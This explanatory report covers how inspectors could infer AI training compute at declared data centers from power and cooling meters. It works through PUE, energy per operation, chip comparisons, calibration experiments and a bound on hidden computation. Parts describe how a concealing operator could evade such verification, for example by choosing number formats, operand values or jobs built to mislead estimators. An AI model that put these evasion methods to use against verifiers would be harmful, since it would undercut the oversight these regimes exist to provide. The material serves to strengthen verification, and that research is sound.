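# Inferring AI training from data-center power and cooling measurements

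## What a power or cooling meter is meant to show about a declared data center

A data center is a building full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The largest AI data centers hold many thousands of specialized chips. Several proposals for governing AI, within one country or by treaty, would set rules on what these facilities may compute, and someone would have to check compliance. One candidate method is to measure power and cooling. An inspector who isn't allowed to read the operator's code and has no reason to trust the operator's software can still meter the electricity entering the building and the heat leaving it.

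The *operator* runs the facility, and the *verifier* is the outside party that checks it. A *declared* facility is one whose existence, hardware and permitted uses the operator has reported to the verifier. A meter inside a declared facility does not help the verifier find unreported data centers.

A verifier might want to know how much computation ran in the facility over some period, or what type of computation it was. These questions need different evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) covers only the amount. Every arithmetic operation uses some energy, so the total energy used limits the total work done, and a single cumulative reading at the end of the month might be enough to set that limit. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) covers the type of work, using the shape of the power draw over time.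 Training repeats one step again and again, and the load rises and falls with it, roughly once a second. A monthly total doesn't show this swing. A verifier who recognizes the swing can tell that training took place, but still doesn't know how large the run was.

### Training runs and the thresholds set on them

*Training* produces a model by running it on large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each step. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually much shorter and for a narrower purpose. *Inference* is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. All three use the same basic arithmetic, often on the same chips, which is the main reason they are hard to tell apart from outside.

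Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that most AI work uses, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Rules on AI single out training runs with very high FLOP totals for several reasons. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla*, noted that total training compute had proved to be an indicator of a model's capabilities, and that the largest runs need hundreds or thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Runs that large have a physical and logistical footprint, so a rule can target them without covering personal computers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that computing hardware can be counted and withheld, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It also notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90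 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

Two legal thresholds recur in this literature. US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, until the next administration revoked the order in 2025. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, in Article 51, according to the guide at agentliability-eu.pages.dev. A model at or above it is classed as posing "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties such as adversarial testing and incident reporting. The European threshold still appears to stand, since the act that amended the law on July 27, 2026 rolled back nothing already in force, according to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. However, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the figure reflects the technology of 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that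 the European Commission had not committed to an update.

An NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip from 2020, has a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats. Real jobs run below this peak because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of the peak that a job achieves is its *utilization*, which is commonly about 50 percent in training. At that utilization, 10,000 A100s would take about 74 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time.

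The size of a training run is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it because it makes verification tractable. They expect it to become insufficient as better algorithms achieve more with less computation, and as more of the risk comes from later training stages and from inference.

### From the grid connection to the chip, and out as heat

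*Power* is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. *Energy* is power added up over time, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. A chip that draws 700 watts for an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours, or about 2.5 million joules.

Electricity reaches a data center at high voltage through its grid connection, and transformers step the voltage down. The supply then passes through backup equipment, usually batteries that supply power for the first moments of an outage and generators that then take over, and on to distribution units that feed the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. Inside each server, a power supply converts alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside the chip lower the voltage again. Some energy turns to heat at every conversion, and nearly all the rest turns to heat in the servers because computation stores almost no energy. Air or liquid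 carries that heat to chillers, cooling towers or outdoor fans.

A verifier can measure at several places along this route.

| Metering point | Load behind the meter | What complicates the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The whole site | Cooling, conversion losses, on-site generation and storage |
| Rack, or the distribution unit that feeds it | Servers and network equipment | Ordinary processors, memory, fans and power-supply losses |
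| Supply cable of one accelerator board | One AI chip with its memory | The number of sensors needed |
| The chip's own sensors | The chip, often in detail | Software and hardware under the operator's control |
| Cooling loop | Heat from whatever the loop cools | Delay, and heat that leaves by other routes |

The *IT load* is the electricity that servers and network equipment draw, excluding cooling and conversion losses. *Power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, is total facility energy divided by IT energy, so a PUE of 1.25 means that the facility uses a quarter of a unit of energy on overhead for every unit used by IT equipment. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and the verifier knows only that its PUE is between 1.2 and 1.3. The IT load is then between about 77 and 83 megawatts. If each AI chip with its share of the server draws 1.3 kilowatts, the difference of about 6.4 megawatts could power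 nearly 5,000 chips.

Moving the meter closer to the chips removes this kind of error but requires more equipment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate that a few standard electricity meters could cover an entire data center. Precise readings for individual chips might require redesigned servers and thousands of measuring devices, one between each chip and its power supply. Researchers do measure individual chips in the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for instance, uses current measurements from an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-center accelerator. Kimpson and colleagues assume that meters a verifier could retrofit to an existing facility and secure against tampering would be placed at the rack or the facility input.

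A meter farther from the chip also shows less detail about how power draw changes over time. A meter's *sampling rate* is how often it reports, and its *integration window* is the period over which it averages each reading. A utility meter that reports one average every fifteen minutes can measure total energy but can't show a pattern that repeats every second. The retrofitted meters that Kimpson and colleagues have in mind would report about ten times a second, a million times slower than the 10-megahertz current probes used on single boards. Power supplies, distribution equipment and energy storage between the chip and the meter can smooth the signal further, and other loads on the circuit dilute it.

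Wherever the meter is placed, the operator controls the jobs, number formats, clock speeds, fans and machine idle states behind it, while the verifier controls at most the meter. This is the reason to use an *off-chip meter*, a sensor such as a current clamp that is physically separate from the chips, rather than *on-chip telemetry*, the readings that a chip reports about itself. Some inspection is still necessary even with a trusted meter, because it cannot measure power from a cable that bypasses it or from an unmetered generator. Baker and colleagues suggest inspections for both, and a comparison of the metered draw with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

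### Proposals for sensors outside the chip

The early proposals did not rely on meters. Under Shavit's, the chips' firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, the operator would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the transcripts. These records contain far more information than any electricity reading, but they depend on security features inside the chip, and Shavit conceded that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked them.

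*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats energy monitoring as a separate verification method. It says a state could do this without the other side's consent, using either grid data obtained through espionage or devices that measure activity on the grid. According to the paper, a reasonably accurate figure for the energy reaching a data center should make it possible to approximate the number of FLOPs completed there. The paper adds that readings this coarse may catch only large violations, and that detecting smaller ones may require finer metering.

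Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about the conversion, and their argument seems stronger. A chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill, and they see no simple way to deduce its rate of computation from outside measurements.

Their answer is to let the sensors do only part of the work. Of the six independent "layers" of verification in their report, one consists of off-chip analog sensors, which record quantities such as power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The operator declares its jobs, and the verifier re-runs random portions of them on trusted computers to confirm that they are genuine. The sensors then serve to check that the confirmed jobs add up to roughly everything the facility did, a procedure called *compute accounting*. The report outlines three ways to do the sum:

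- Use the meters to count the hours in which chips were active, and compare them with the hours the declared jobs would need if run efficiently.
- Estimate the number of operations from the power draw, and compare it with the operations in the declared jobs.
- Compare the recorded pattern of power or data traffic with the pattern expected from each declared job.

A facility with 10,000 A100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs account for 90 percent of them, the other 10 percent could supply about 4 × 10^23 FLOP at 50 percent utilization. That is 4 percent of the European threshold, so an undeclared run would need more than two years to reach the threshold at that rate. With 100,000 chips and the same 10 percent gap, it would need two and a half months. A verifier therefore needs greater precision at larger sites.

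The proposal favors a sensor layer because it could be added to chips already in service, and because its devices could be simple and built for security from the start, whereas AI chips are designed for speed, often by companies one side distrusts. However, the verifier must infer what a chip did from outside, using methods that are not yet fully developed. Tight error margins might require a sensor for every chip, which means manufacturing and installing millions of them; one per rack would be cheaper but less exact. The re-running needs separate trusted computers, and the operator will want proof that the sensors can't be used to spy. The proposal considers the approach suited to agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared fraction of computing, and warns that it can probably be circumvented until substantial further research is done. The UN Scientific Advisory Board identifies a more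 basic limit, which is that a tamper-detecting power meter can authenticate its own readings but not the content of the computation.

Researchers have been more doubtful about using power draw to recognize the type of work. Baker and colleagues treat high-level workload classification as a supplement, because distinguishing development from deployment doesn't show which development or deployment took place. Scher and Thiergart expect classification to be difficult against a well-resourced state, which might accept, say, 20 percent slower training to disguise its work. They propose strengthening the method by giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector confirms that the chips are running an approved job and records their power draw during that job as a baseline. Afterwards the inspector needs only the meter, and asks to see the code again if the draw departs from the baseline.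 Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how stable the baseline would be over months of software updates.

### Honest, careless and concealing operators

How useful a meter reading is depends on who runs the data center. Shavit distinguished between law-abiding companies, negligent companies, and criminals or rival governments, and the same distinction applies to metering.

An honest operator wants to show that it complies, but it risks a false alarm, in which the test flags a compliant facility as a violator. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of compliant observations that the test flags. For example, if the verifier assumes efficient programming and the operator's code is mediocre, the declared jobs will not account for all the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest technical help for operators in that position.

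A careless operator breaks a rule or files a wrong declaration but doesn't change how the facility runs in response to the meter. The facility's power draw is the same as it would be without a meter, so results from ordinary, cooperative experiments apply fairly directly.

They apply much less well to an operator who is trying to hide computation. Shavit borrowed the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that would gain from a violation but will commit it only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator knows about the meter and chooses its workload accordingly. Most research on data-center power works out how much power known jobs draw, whereas a verifier has to infer the jobs from the power, and many different jobs can produce the same reading. Kimpson and colleagues quantify this ambiguity with a *hidden-compute bound*, the largest undeclared computation that an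 energy reading cannot rule out, expressed as a fraction of what the machine could have done.

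## Converting metered electricity into an estimate of computation

The simplest case is one in which nobody hides anything. The operator truthfully reports its hardware, number formats and efficiency, and the verifier only has to turn a reading in gigawatt-hours into a number of operations. The conversion goes as follows:

1. Read the energy that entered the site over the period.
2. Divide it by PUE to remove cooling and power-conversion losses.
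3. Subtract the energy that went to IT equipment doing no AI work, such as idle servers, storage and ordinary processors.
4. Divide the rest by the energy per operation.

As a formula:

C = (E / PUE − E_other) / e

Here C is the number of operations, E is the metered energy, E_other is the energy subtracted in step 3, and e is the energy per operation, usually given in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule).

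Suppose a site meter records 60 gigawatt-hours in a month, the PUE is 1.2, and 2 gigawatt-hours went to idle and unrelated equipment. The AI servers then used 48 gigawatt-hours, or 1.7 × 10^14 joules. At 3.2 picojoules per operation, which is about right for NVIDIA's H100 chip, they performed about 5.4 × 10^25 operations. Nearly all the error in this estimate comes from the inputs.

### Overhead and idle equipment

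Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware and data centers, has estimated how a site uses power when running at full load on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system with newer chips than the H100. For every watt that the AI chips (GPUs) draw, their servers draw 1.53 watts in total. Switches and management machines outside the servers raise that by a factor of 1.14, and cooling, lighting and losses raise it by a further factor of 1.4. The site therefore draws about 2.44 watts for each watt the GPUs draw, so the GPUs account for about 41 percent of its power. These ratios come mostly from specifications and reference designs, and a real site may differ.

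PUE varies a good deal between sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, but notes that Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. The assumed values are for peak load. A verifier with a monthly energy total needs that month's average, which is usually slightly lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

The correction for idle equipment is smaller. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports GPU power logged several times a second while the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo language models. Each H100 averaged over 600 watts during active training and just over 100 watts while the system paused to save a copy of the model. If an idle chip also draws 100 watts, ten thousand idle chips draw a megawatt. The formula would convert that megawatt into about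 8 × 10^23 operations a month unless the verifier subtracted it first.

The verifier can subtract the electricity used by the AI servers' CPUs, memory and fans and use an energy per operation for the GPU alone, or leave it in and use an energy per operation for the whole server. Subtracting it and then using the whole-server figure would correct for the same overhead twice. The whole-server method is more practical when the meter is at the rack or the grid connection, because a meter there can't separate the GPUs' consumption from the fans'.

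### Energy per operation

A server that draws P watts for each chip, and whose chips have a peak rate of F operations per second and a utilization of u, performs F × u operations per second on each chip. The energy per operation is therefore:

e = P / (F × u)

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. To cover processors, network switches and storage, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this by 1.82, a factor based on the specifications of NVIDIA's own H100 server. The result is 1,274 watts per chip. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports NVIDIA's peak rate for the chip as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. At 40 percent utilization, the chip performs about 396 trillion operations per second. Dividing 1,274 watts by that rate gives about 3.2 picojoules per operation.

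The 40 percent comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. Meta achieved between 38 and 43 percent on up to 16,384 H100s. Other training runs have achieved higher utilization, usually with fewer chips. The H100s in *Deep Ignorance* averaged 56 percent, and Meta's earlier LLaMA 65B reached 49.5 percent on 2,048 A100s, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). Utilization also varies within a project. *ALLaM* (2024), which describes an Arabic and English model, reports between 135 and 167 trillion operations per second on each A100, or 43 to 54 percent, depending on the number of chips, the batch size and how the work was divided. No training run gets close to 100 percent. *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 trillion operations per second, 80 percent of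 the advertised peak, as the most an H100 can achieve in practice on matrix multiplication, the main operation in training.

The estimate also depends on which operations the verifier counts. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. The meter registers the energy for this repeated work, so Kimpson and colleagues count every operation that the hardware executes. Developers, however, often publish only the number of operations that the training algorithm requires. For Google's PaLM, *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives a utilization of 57.8 percent by the hardware count and 46.2 percent by the algorithm's count, and attributes the difference partly to recomputation. A verifier who mixed the two counts for that run would be wrong by about a quarter.

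Number format affects the estimate even more. An H100's peak rate in 8-bit floating point is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 16-bit rate. If power and utilization stayed the same, each operation would use 1.6 picojoules instead of 3.2. An 8-bit run would therefore reach a threshold that counts all operations alike, such as the one in the revoked US order, with roughly half the electricity of a 16-bit run. Meta reported its Llama 3 utilization relative to the 16-bit peak, but Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers.

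### Newer and older chips

Epoch AI expresses the size of a data center in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak 8-bit rate. This lets readers compare hardware without knowing each chip's specifications. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 ranked second in the November update, behind the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which had about 1,037 megawatts.

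The computing capacity of Colossus 2 can be estimated from that of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 should have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had earlier projected 1.4 million. Using the lower figure, Colossus 2 needs about 790 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,274 watts for an actual H100 and its share of the server. Horinger, which runs mainly on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, needs about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent.

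The following comparison assumes 40 percent utilization everywhere and a 16-bit rate that is half the 8-bit rate, as on the H100. It also treats the 170 megawatts at Horinger as IT power.

| Hardware | IT power per H100-equivalent | Energy per 16-bit operation | IT energy for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 1.27 kW | 3.2 pJ | 89 GWh |
| Colossus 2 | 0.79 kW | 2.0 pJ | 55 GWh |
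| Huawei Horinger | 2.1 kW | 5.3 pJ | 147 GWh |

Colossus 2 performs two to three times as much computation per kilowatt-hour as Horinger. A verifier who applied the same conversion constant to both sites would badly misjudge at least one of them. These constants also go out of date as operators replace their chips, so the verifier needs a current hardware inventory for each site.

### The electricity and time needed for 10^26 operations

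On H100 servers, 10^26 operations at 3.2 picojoules each take 3.2 × 10^14 joules, or about 89 gigawatt-hours. With a PUE of 1.2, the meter at the grid connection would record 107 gigawatt-hours. For the same number of operations on the hardware at Colossus 2, the servers would use 55 gigawatt-hours and the whole site 66. Training in 8-bit could halve both Colossus 2 figures.

At its full IT load of 946 megawatts, Colossus 2 uses 22.7 gigawatt-hours a day. It could perform 10^26 16-bit operations in about 2.4 days, or the same number of 8-bit operations in 1.2 days. A site with the same load and only H100s would need 3.9 days for the 16-bit operations. Colossus 2 would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about six hours at 16-bit precision.

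These times assume that the whole site works on one job at full power, which is unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. That would lengthen 2.4 days to between three and four. An operator may also divide its chips among many users and jobs. The power figure is also an estimate, made from outside the site. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A meter would remove that error but not the uncertainty in energy per operation.

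### Checks against published training runs

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to test the formula. Meta gives the training time as 30.84 million H100-hours, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 1,274 watts per chip, the servers would have used about 39 gigawatt-hours. Dividing that by 3.2 picojoules per operation gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, which is 16 percent too high.

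The published numbers imply an average of 342 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 35 percent utilization, somewhat below the 38 to 43 percent that Meta reported for the run. The difference may be time lost to interruptions, most often from faulty GPUs or GPU memory. The GPU-hours may also include later training stages outside the budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The calculation checks the utilization figure but not the power figure, because it uses no meter readings and Meta's 700 watts is the chip's rated maximum.

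Morrison and colleagues offer a better test, because they measured power. They report 157 megawatt-hours for OLMo 2 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights that the Allen Institute trained on 4 trillion tokens (word fragments). Their carbon figure shows that this total includes a PUE of 1.2, so the GPUs used about 131 megawatt-hours. A common rule, which *MLSYSIM* also uses, is that training takes six operations per weight per token. By that rule, training took about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, and the GPUs used about 2.8 picojoules per operation.

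An H100 that draws 600 watts at 40 percent utilization would use only 1.5 picojoules per operation. A verifier who assumed that value would have estimated nearly twice the true amount of computation. The institute's 1-billion-weight model, trained on 3 trillion tokens with 30 megawatt-hours, used 5 picojoules per operation by the same calculation, so the estimate would be about three times the true amount. OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights but activates only 1 billion for each token, used about as much energy per trillion tokens as the 1-billion-weight model.

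These comparisons are rough because the researchers logged one server in each run and scaled up to the rest, and because the model sizes are round numbers. The entry for their 13-billion-weight model is less useful because it lists 230 megawatt-hours, but its carbon figure implies about 288. Still, the energy per operation differed by a factor of 1.8 between two models that one developer trained on the same type of chip in the same data center.

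All of these checks overestimate the computation if the verifier assumes good efficiency and the training was inefficient, because inefficient training uses more energy per operation. An honest operator therefore risks a false alarm. The largest runs are probably easier to estimate, because their cost gives developers a strong reason to tune them for efficiency.

### How wide the range becomes

Suppose the meter at a site's grid connection records 100 gigawatt-hours, and the verifier knows only that the operator ran large, reasonably efficient training jobs on H100s or newer NVIDIA chips. The uncertain inputs would then have roughly these ranges:

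| Input | Value giving the least computation | Value giving the most | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.4 | 1.1 | × 1.3 |
| Utilization | 35% | 55% | × 1.6 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | × 2.0 |
| Hardware | H100 servers | As efficient as Colossus 2 | × 1.6 |

Consumption of 100 gigawatt-hours corresponds to 7 × 10^25 operations if all four inputs take the values that give the least computation, and to 4.5 × 10^26 if they take the values that give the most. This range spans a factor of about 6.5 and includes the 10^26 threshold. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the realistic range is narrower, but the verifier can't say by how much without more information.

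Most of the information needed to narrow the estimate has to come from the operator. If the verifier knows that the PUE was 1.2, all the chips were H100s and all the work was 16-bit, then only utilization is uncertain, and the range shrinks to between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations. This estimate is useful, but it depends on the operator's declaration being truthful. An operator who wanted to mislead the verifier could push the energy per operation well outside the assumed ranges.

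### Calibration experiments on small machines

A verifier could avoid guessing utilization by running known jobs on the same hardware and measuring the energy they use. A researcher has tried this on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer limited to 25 watts, and then on a workstation with two NVIDIA V100s, data-center GPUs several generations old.

Both experiments used much the same method. A script trained small language models of many shapes and sizes on random tokens, and a software counter recorded the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices. The estimator had no access to the code. It took the energy used during a job, subtracted the idle baseline, a fixed overhead and an allowance for moving data, and divided the result by an energy per operation. The researcher fitted these constants to some of the jobs and tested the estimator on the rest, repeating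 this for 200 random splits.

On the Jetson, the signals were power and memory-controller activity. The researcher used only the 21 of 26 training configurations that kept the GPU busy at least 80 percent of the time, and repeatedly split them into 14 for calibration and 7 for testing. The mean absolute error was 4.5 percent, with almost no average bias, but 59 percent of the splits contained at least one job with an error above 10 percent.

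The V100 experiment added traffic on the link between the two GPUs as a third signal. It used 88 configurations, each run ten times, with two-thirds used for calibration. The median error rose from 12.9 percent with power alone to 15.1 percent with all three signals. A small neural network, which could fit more complicated relationships among the signals and the length of the job, reduced the error to 10.4 percent. When the researcher designed jobs to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 percent, and the worst estimate was 41 percent too low.

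The result for power alone suggests that a verifier may not need to monitor memory or network traffic. But the test conditions were favorable. The 80 percent rule excluded the jobs that left the GPUs idle most often. Each experiment used a single number format, 32-bit on the Jetson and 16-bit on the V100s, and calibrated and tested the estimator on the same machine. The power readings came from built-in sensors, and the estimator used the GPU's own activity reading to tell when a job began and ended. An external meter on a building with many overlapping jobs would provide neither reading.

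At full load, Colossus 2 could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 16-bit operations in 30 days. A 10 percent error would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations, more than an entire training run at the US threshold. Random errors would partly cancel over many jobs, but a calibration error would shift the estimate for every job in the same direction.

### Other electricity users with the same load

The formula gives a meaningful estimate only if AI chips are using the electricity, which the size of the load doesn't show. It converts any amount of energy into a number of operations, even if the electricity is used for refrigeration. A steady load of 10 megawatts, entered as the IT load of H100 servers, gives about 8 × 10^24 operations a month, enough to reach the European threshold in 37 days.

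*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well the size of a load distinguishes AI facilities from other customers in utility records. Data centers tend to draw high, continuous power that changes little between day and night, which separates them from most commercial buildings but not from many other users. At 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents by the paper's estimate, customers with similar loads include aluminum and other smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital or university campuses. Cryptocurrency mines are an especially close match because they also consist of computers running around the clock. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts and individual sites of up to 500 megawatts. Several hundred data centers worldwide, and possibly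 more than 1,300, also exceed 10 megawatts, and many of them have no connection to AI.

At 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents, the comparison group is much larger and includes ordinary hospitals, hotels, supermarkets with extensive refrigeration, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the load alone doesn't identify an AI facility at either size. At 100 kilowatts, such a facility could fit among millions of commercial customers in the United States alone.

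Even at a declared data center, the grid meter alone can't show how much electricity the AI chips use, because the site may also contain ordinary cloud servers or cryptocurrency mining machines, and the meter records only the total. Before converting metered electricity into an estimate of computation, the verifier needs an inspected inventory of the equipment behind the meter and separate meters for the parts of the building that do other work.

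## How much computation an energy reading cannot rule out

A verifier can convert energy into a number of operations only if the operator truthfully reports its hardware, number formats and efficiency. Kimpson and colleagues drop that assumption and estimate how much undeclared computation a chip could perform while keeping its total energy use within what the declared work could have used on its own. For NVIDIA's A100, a verifier who has confirmed that the declared work ran in its declared number format, but knows nothing else about how the chip ran, can't use the energy total to rule out hidden computation of up to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in that format. Further information and assumptions lower the limit to about 0.06 times that capacity, but no verifier can currently satisfy all the conditions.

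The analysis starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

P = r × F + P₀

Here P is the power, F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws however little arithmetic it does. The verifier sees only P.

Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The other 220 watts could support 100 trillion operations a second at 2.2 picojoules each, or 200 trillion at 1.1 picojoules. If the overhead could also be anywhere from 60 to 100 watts, the possible rates run from about 91 to 218 trillion. All these workloads give the same reading, so a better meter would not distinguish them. Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter throughout.

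Baker and colleagues expected this problem and suggested that a verifier might be able to infer only a "menu of options" for each chip, such as one number of operations if it had been training and another if it had been running inference. The operator would then account for the chip by showing the results of one of the options. The newer paper, which shares an author with theirs, calculates how wide the range of options is.

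### Four factors that change the energy per operation

A chip's arithmetic uses energy mainly when transistors switch, so the energy per operation depends on how much circuitry each operation switches and on the supply voltage. Clock speed matters only indirectly, because at a fixed voltage, doubling the clock doubles both the switching power and the number of operations per second, which leaves the energy per operation unchanged.

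| Factor | Why it changes the energy | Most expensive relative to cheapest, on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry | 13.5× |
| Operand values (the numbers being multiplied) | Circuits switch when their input bits change | 1.88× |
| Data locality | Fetching data from distant memory costs more than reusing nearby data | 1.04× |
| Supply voltage | Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage | 1.5× (assumed) |

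Kimpson and colleagues measured the first three by multiplying pairs of 2,048-by-2,048 matrices. At that size, each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, whatever values the matrices contain. They tried all 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. They repeated each multiplication for about 1.5 seconds at a time and read the energy from a counter built into the chip.

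Of the combinations measured, 8-bit integers that were all zero used the least energy, at 0.786 picojoules per operation. 32-bit numbers arranged so that neighboring values differed in every bit used the most, at 19.5 picojoules, or about 25 times as much. Multiplying the three measured ranges gives 26.5, close to the measured ratio, so the factors seem to act almost independently.

The range for number format is wide partly because it includes ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An A100 runs this on general-purpose cores that peak at 19.5 trillion operations a second, while its specialized matrix units reach 312 trillion in 16-bit formats. If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation must have used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

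That remaining factor of two comes almost entirely from the operand values, and other groups have found the same effect. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), an A100 multiplying 64-bit matrices drew 159 watts more with random values than with fixed ones. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the increase in that experiment as 67 percent, with a 4 percent loss of speed. The higher power and lower speed together imply that random values took about 1.74 times as much energy per operation.

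In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) varied the input values, their order and the share of zeros. Power draw on an A100 changed by up to 38 percent, while the running time for each number format stayed constant to within microseconds. The trends were similar on a V100 and an H100. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that a GPU of the H100's generation drew less than 200 watts when the inputs were zeros, but quickly reached its 350-watt limit when they were random.

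Data locality made little difference because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in programs that spend more of their time moving data.

They did not measure the voltage factor, because the shared computer they used didn't let them set the clock, which determines the voltage. They assumed that the voltage varies between about 0.9 and 1.1 volts. Squaring the ratio of those two voltages gives a factor of about 1.5.

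*Going green* (Schoonhoven, Veenboer and colleagues, 2022) provides an independent check on the assumed factor of 1.5. On the A100 tested, the voltage was constant up to about 1,025 megahertz, 72 percent of the maximum clock, and rose at higher clock speeds. Running matrix multiplication 27.5 percent slower gave 50.9 percent more operations per joule, which agrees well with that factor. However, six radio-astronomy programs gained between 49 and 114 percent at lower clock speeds. Both results are for the whole card, and the matrix result also depends on other program settings, so neither isolates the effect of the voltage. They suggest that 1.5 is reasonable for matrix multiplication and may be too low for some other work.

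### The energy limit and the capacity limit

The calculation assumes, in the verifier's favor, that the operator can't forge the meter reading and that the declared computation really ran. The second assumption needs a separate check, such as re-running samples of the declared work. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to mislead a partial re-run is an unsolved problem.

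The verifier calculates the most energy that the declared work could have used and raises an alarm only if the reading is higher. Hidden work can only add energy, so a low reading isn't suspicious. This test doesn't flag an honest operator whose energy use per operation falls within the measured range. A lower alarm threshold would catch more hidden work, but it could also flag honest operators whose data takes more energy to process. This risk is real because random numbers chosen to resemble ordinary model data use about as much energy per operation as the pattern that used the most in the experiments.

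Hidden computation must stay within two limits. The energy limit exists because the declared work may have used less energy than the most the verifier has to allow for. The difference could have paid for other operations. The same is true of the overhead. Dividing the total slack by the lowest cost of a hidden operation gives the limit:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE₀] / r_hidden

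Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest possible energy per declared operation, ΔE₀ is the range of possible overhead energy, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation.

The capacity limit exists because hidden work also needs time on the chip. Let h be the declared utilization, which is the number of declared operations divided by the most the chip could perform in the declared format over the same period. The declared work takes at least a fraction h of the period, leaving at most 1 − h for hidden work. More hidden operations fit into that time if they use a faster format. For example, an A100's peak rate is 624 trillion operations a second for 8-bit integers, twice its 16-bit rate.

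Dividing both limits by the chip's capacity in the declared format gives the hidden-compute bound:

β(h) = the smaller of [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ / F_max] / r_hidden and (1 − h) × γ

F_max is the peak rate in the declared format, ΔP₀ is the overhead range in watts, and γ is the peak rate of the hidden format divided by F_max. The bound expresses hidden operations as a fraction of capacity in the declared format, so it can exceed 1 when the hidden format is faster.

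### The bound for an A100

The range for declared work, 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, comes from the 16-bit measurements. Both values include a share of the chip's idle power, which largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

To estimate the energy used by hidden work, Kimpson and colleagues ran a fixed 16-bit job within a 10-second period, added increasing amounts of 8-bit integer work, and fitted a line to the energy totals. Each added operation used 0.53 picojoules. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a figure 0.26 picojoules higher, because it would have attributed some of the chip's idle power to the added operations. They used the lower 95 percent confidence limit, 0.51 picojoules, which is cautious because assuming less energy per hidden operation produces a larger bound.

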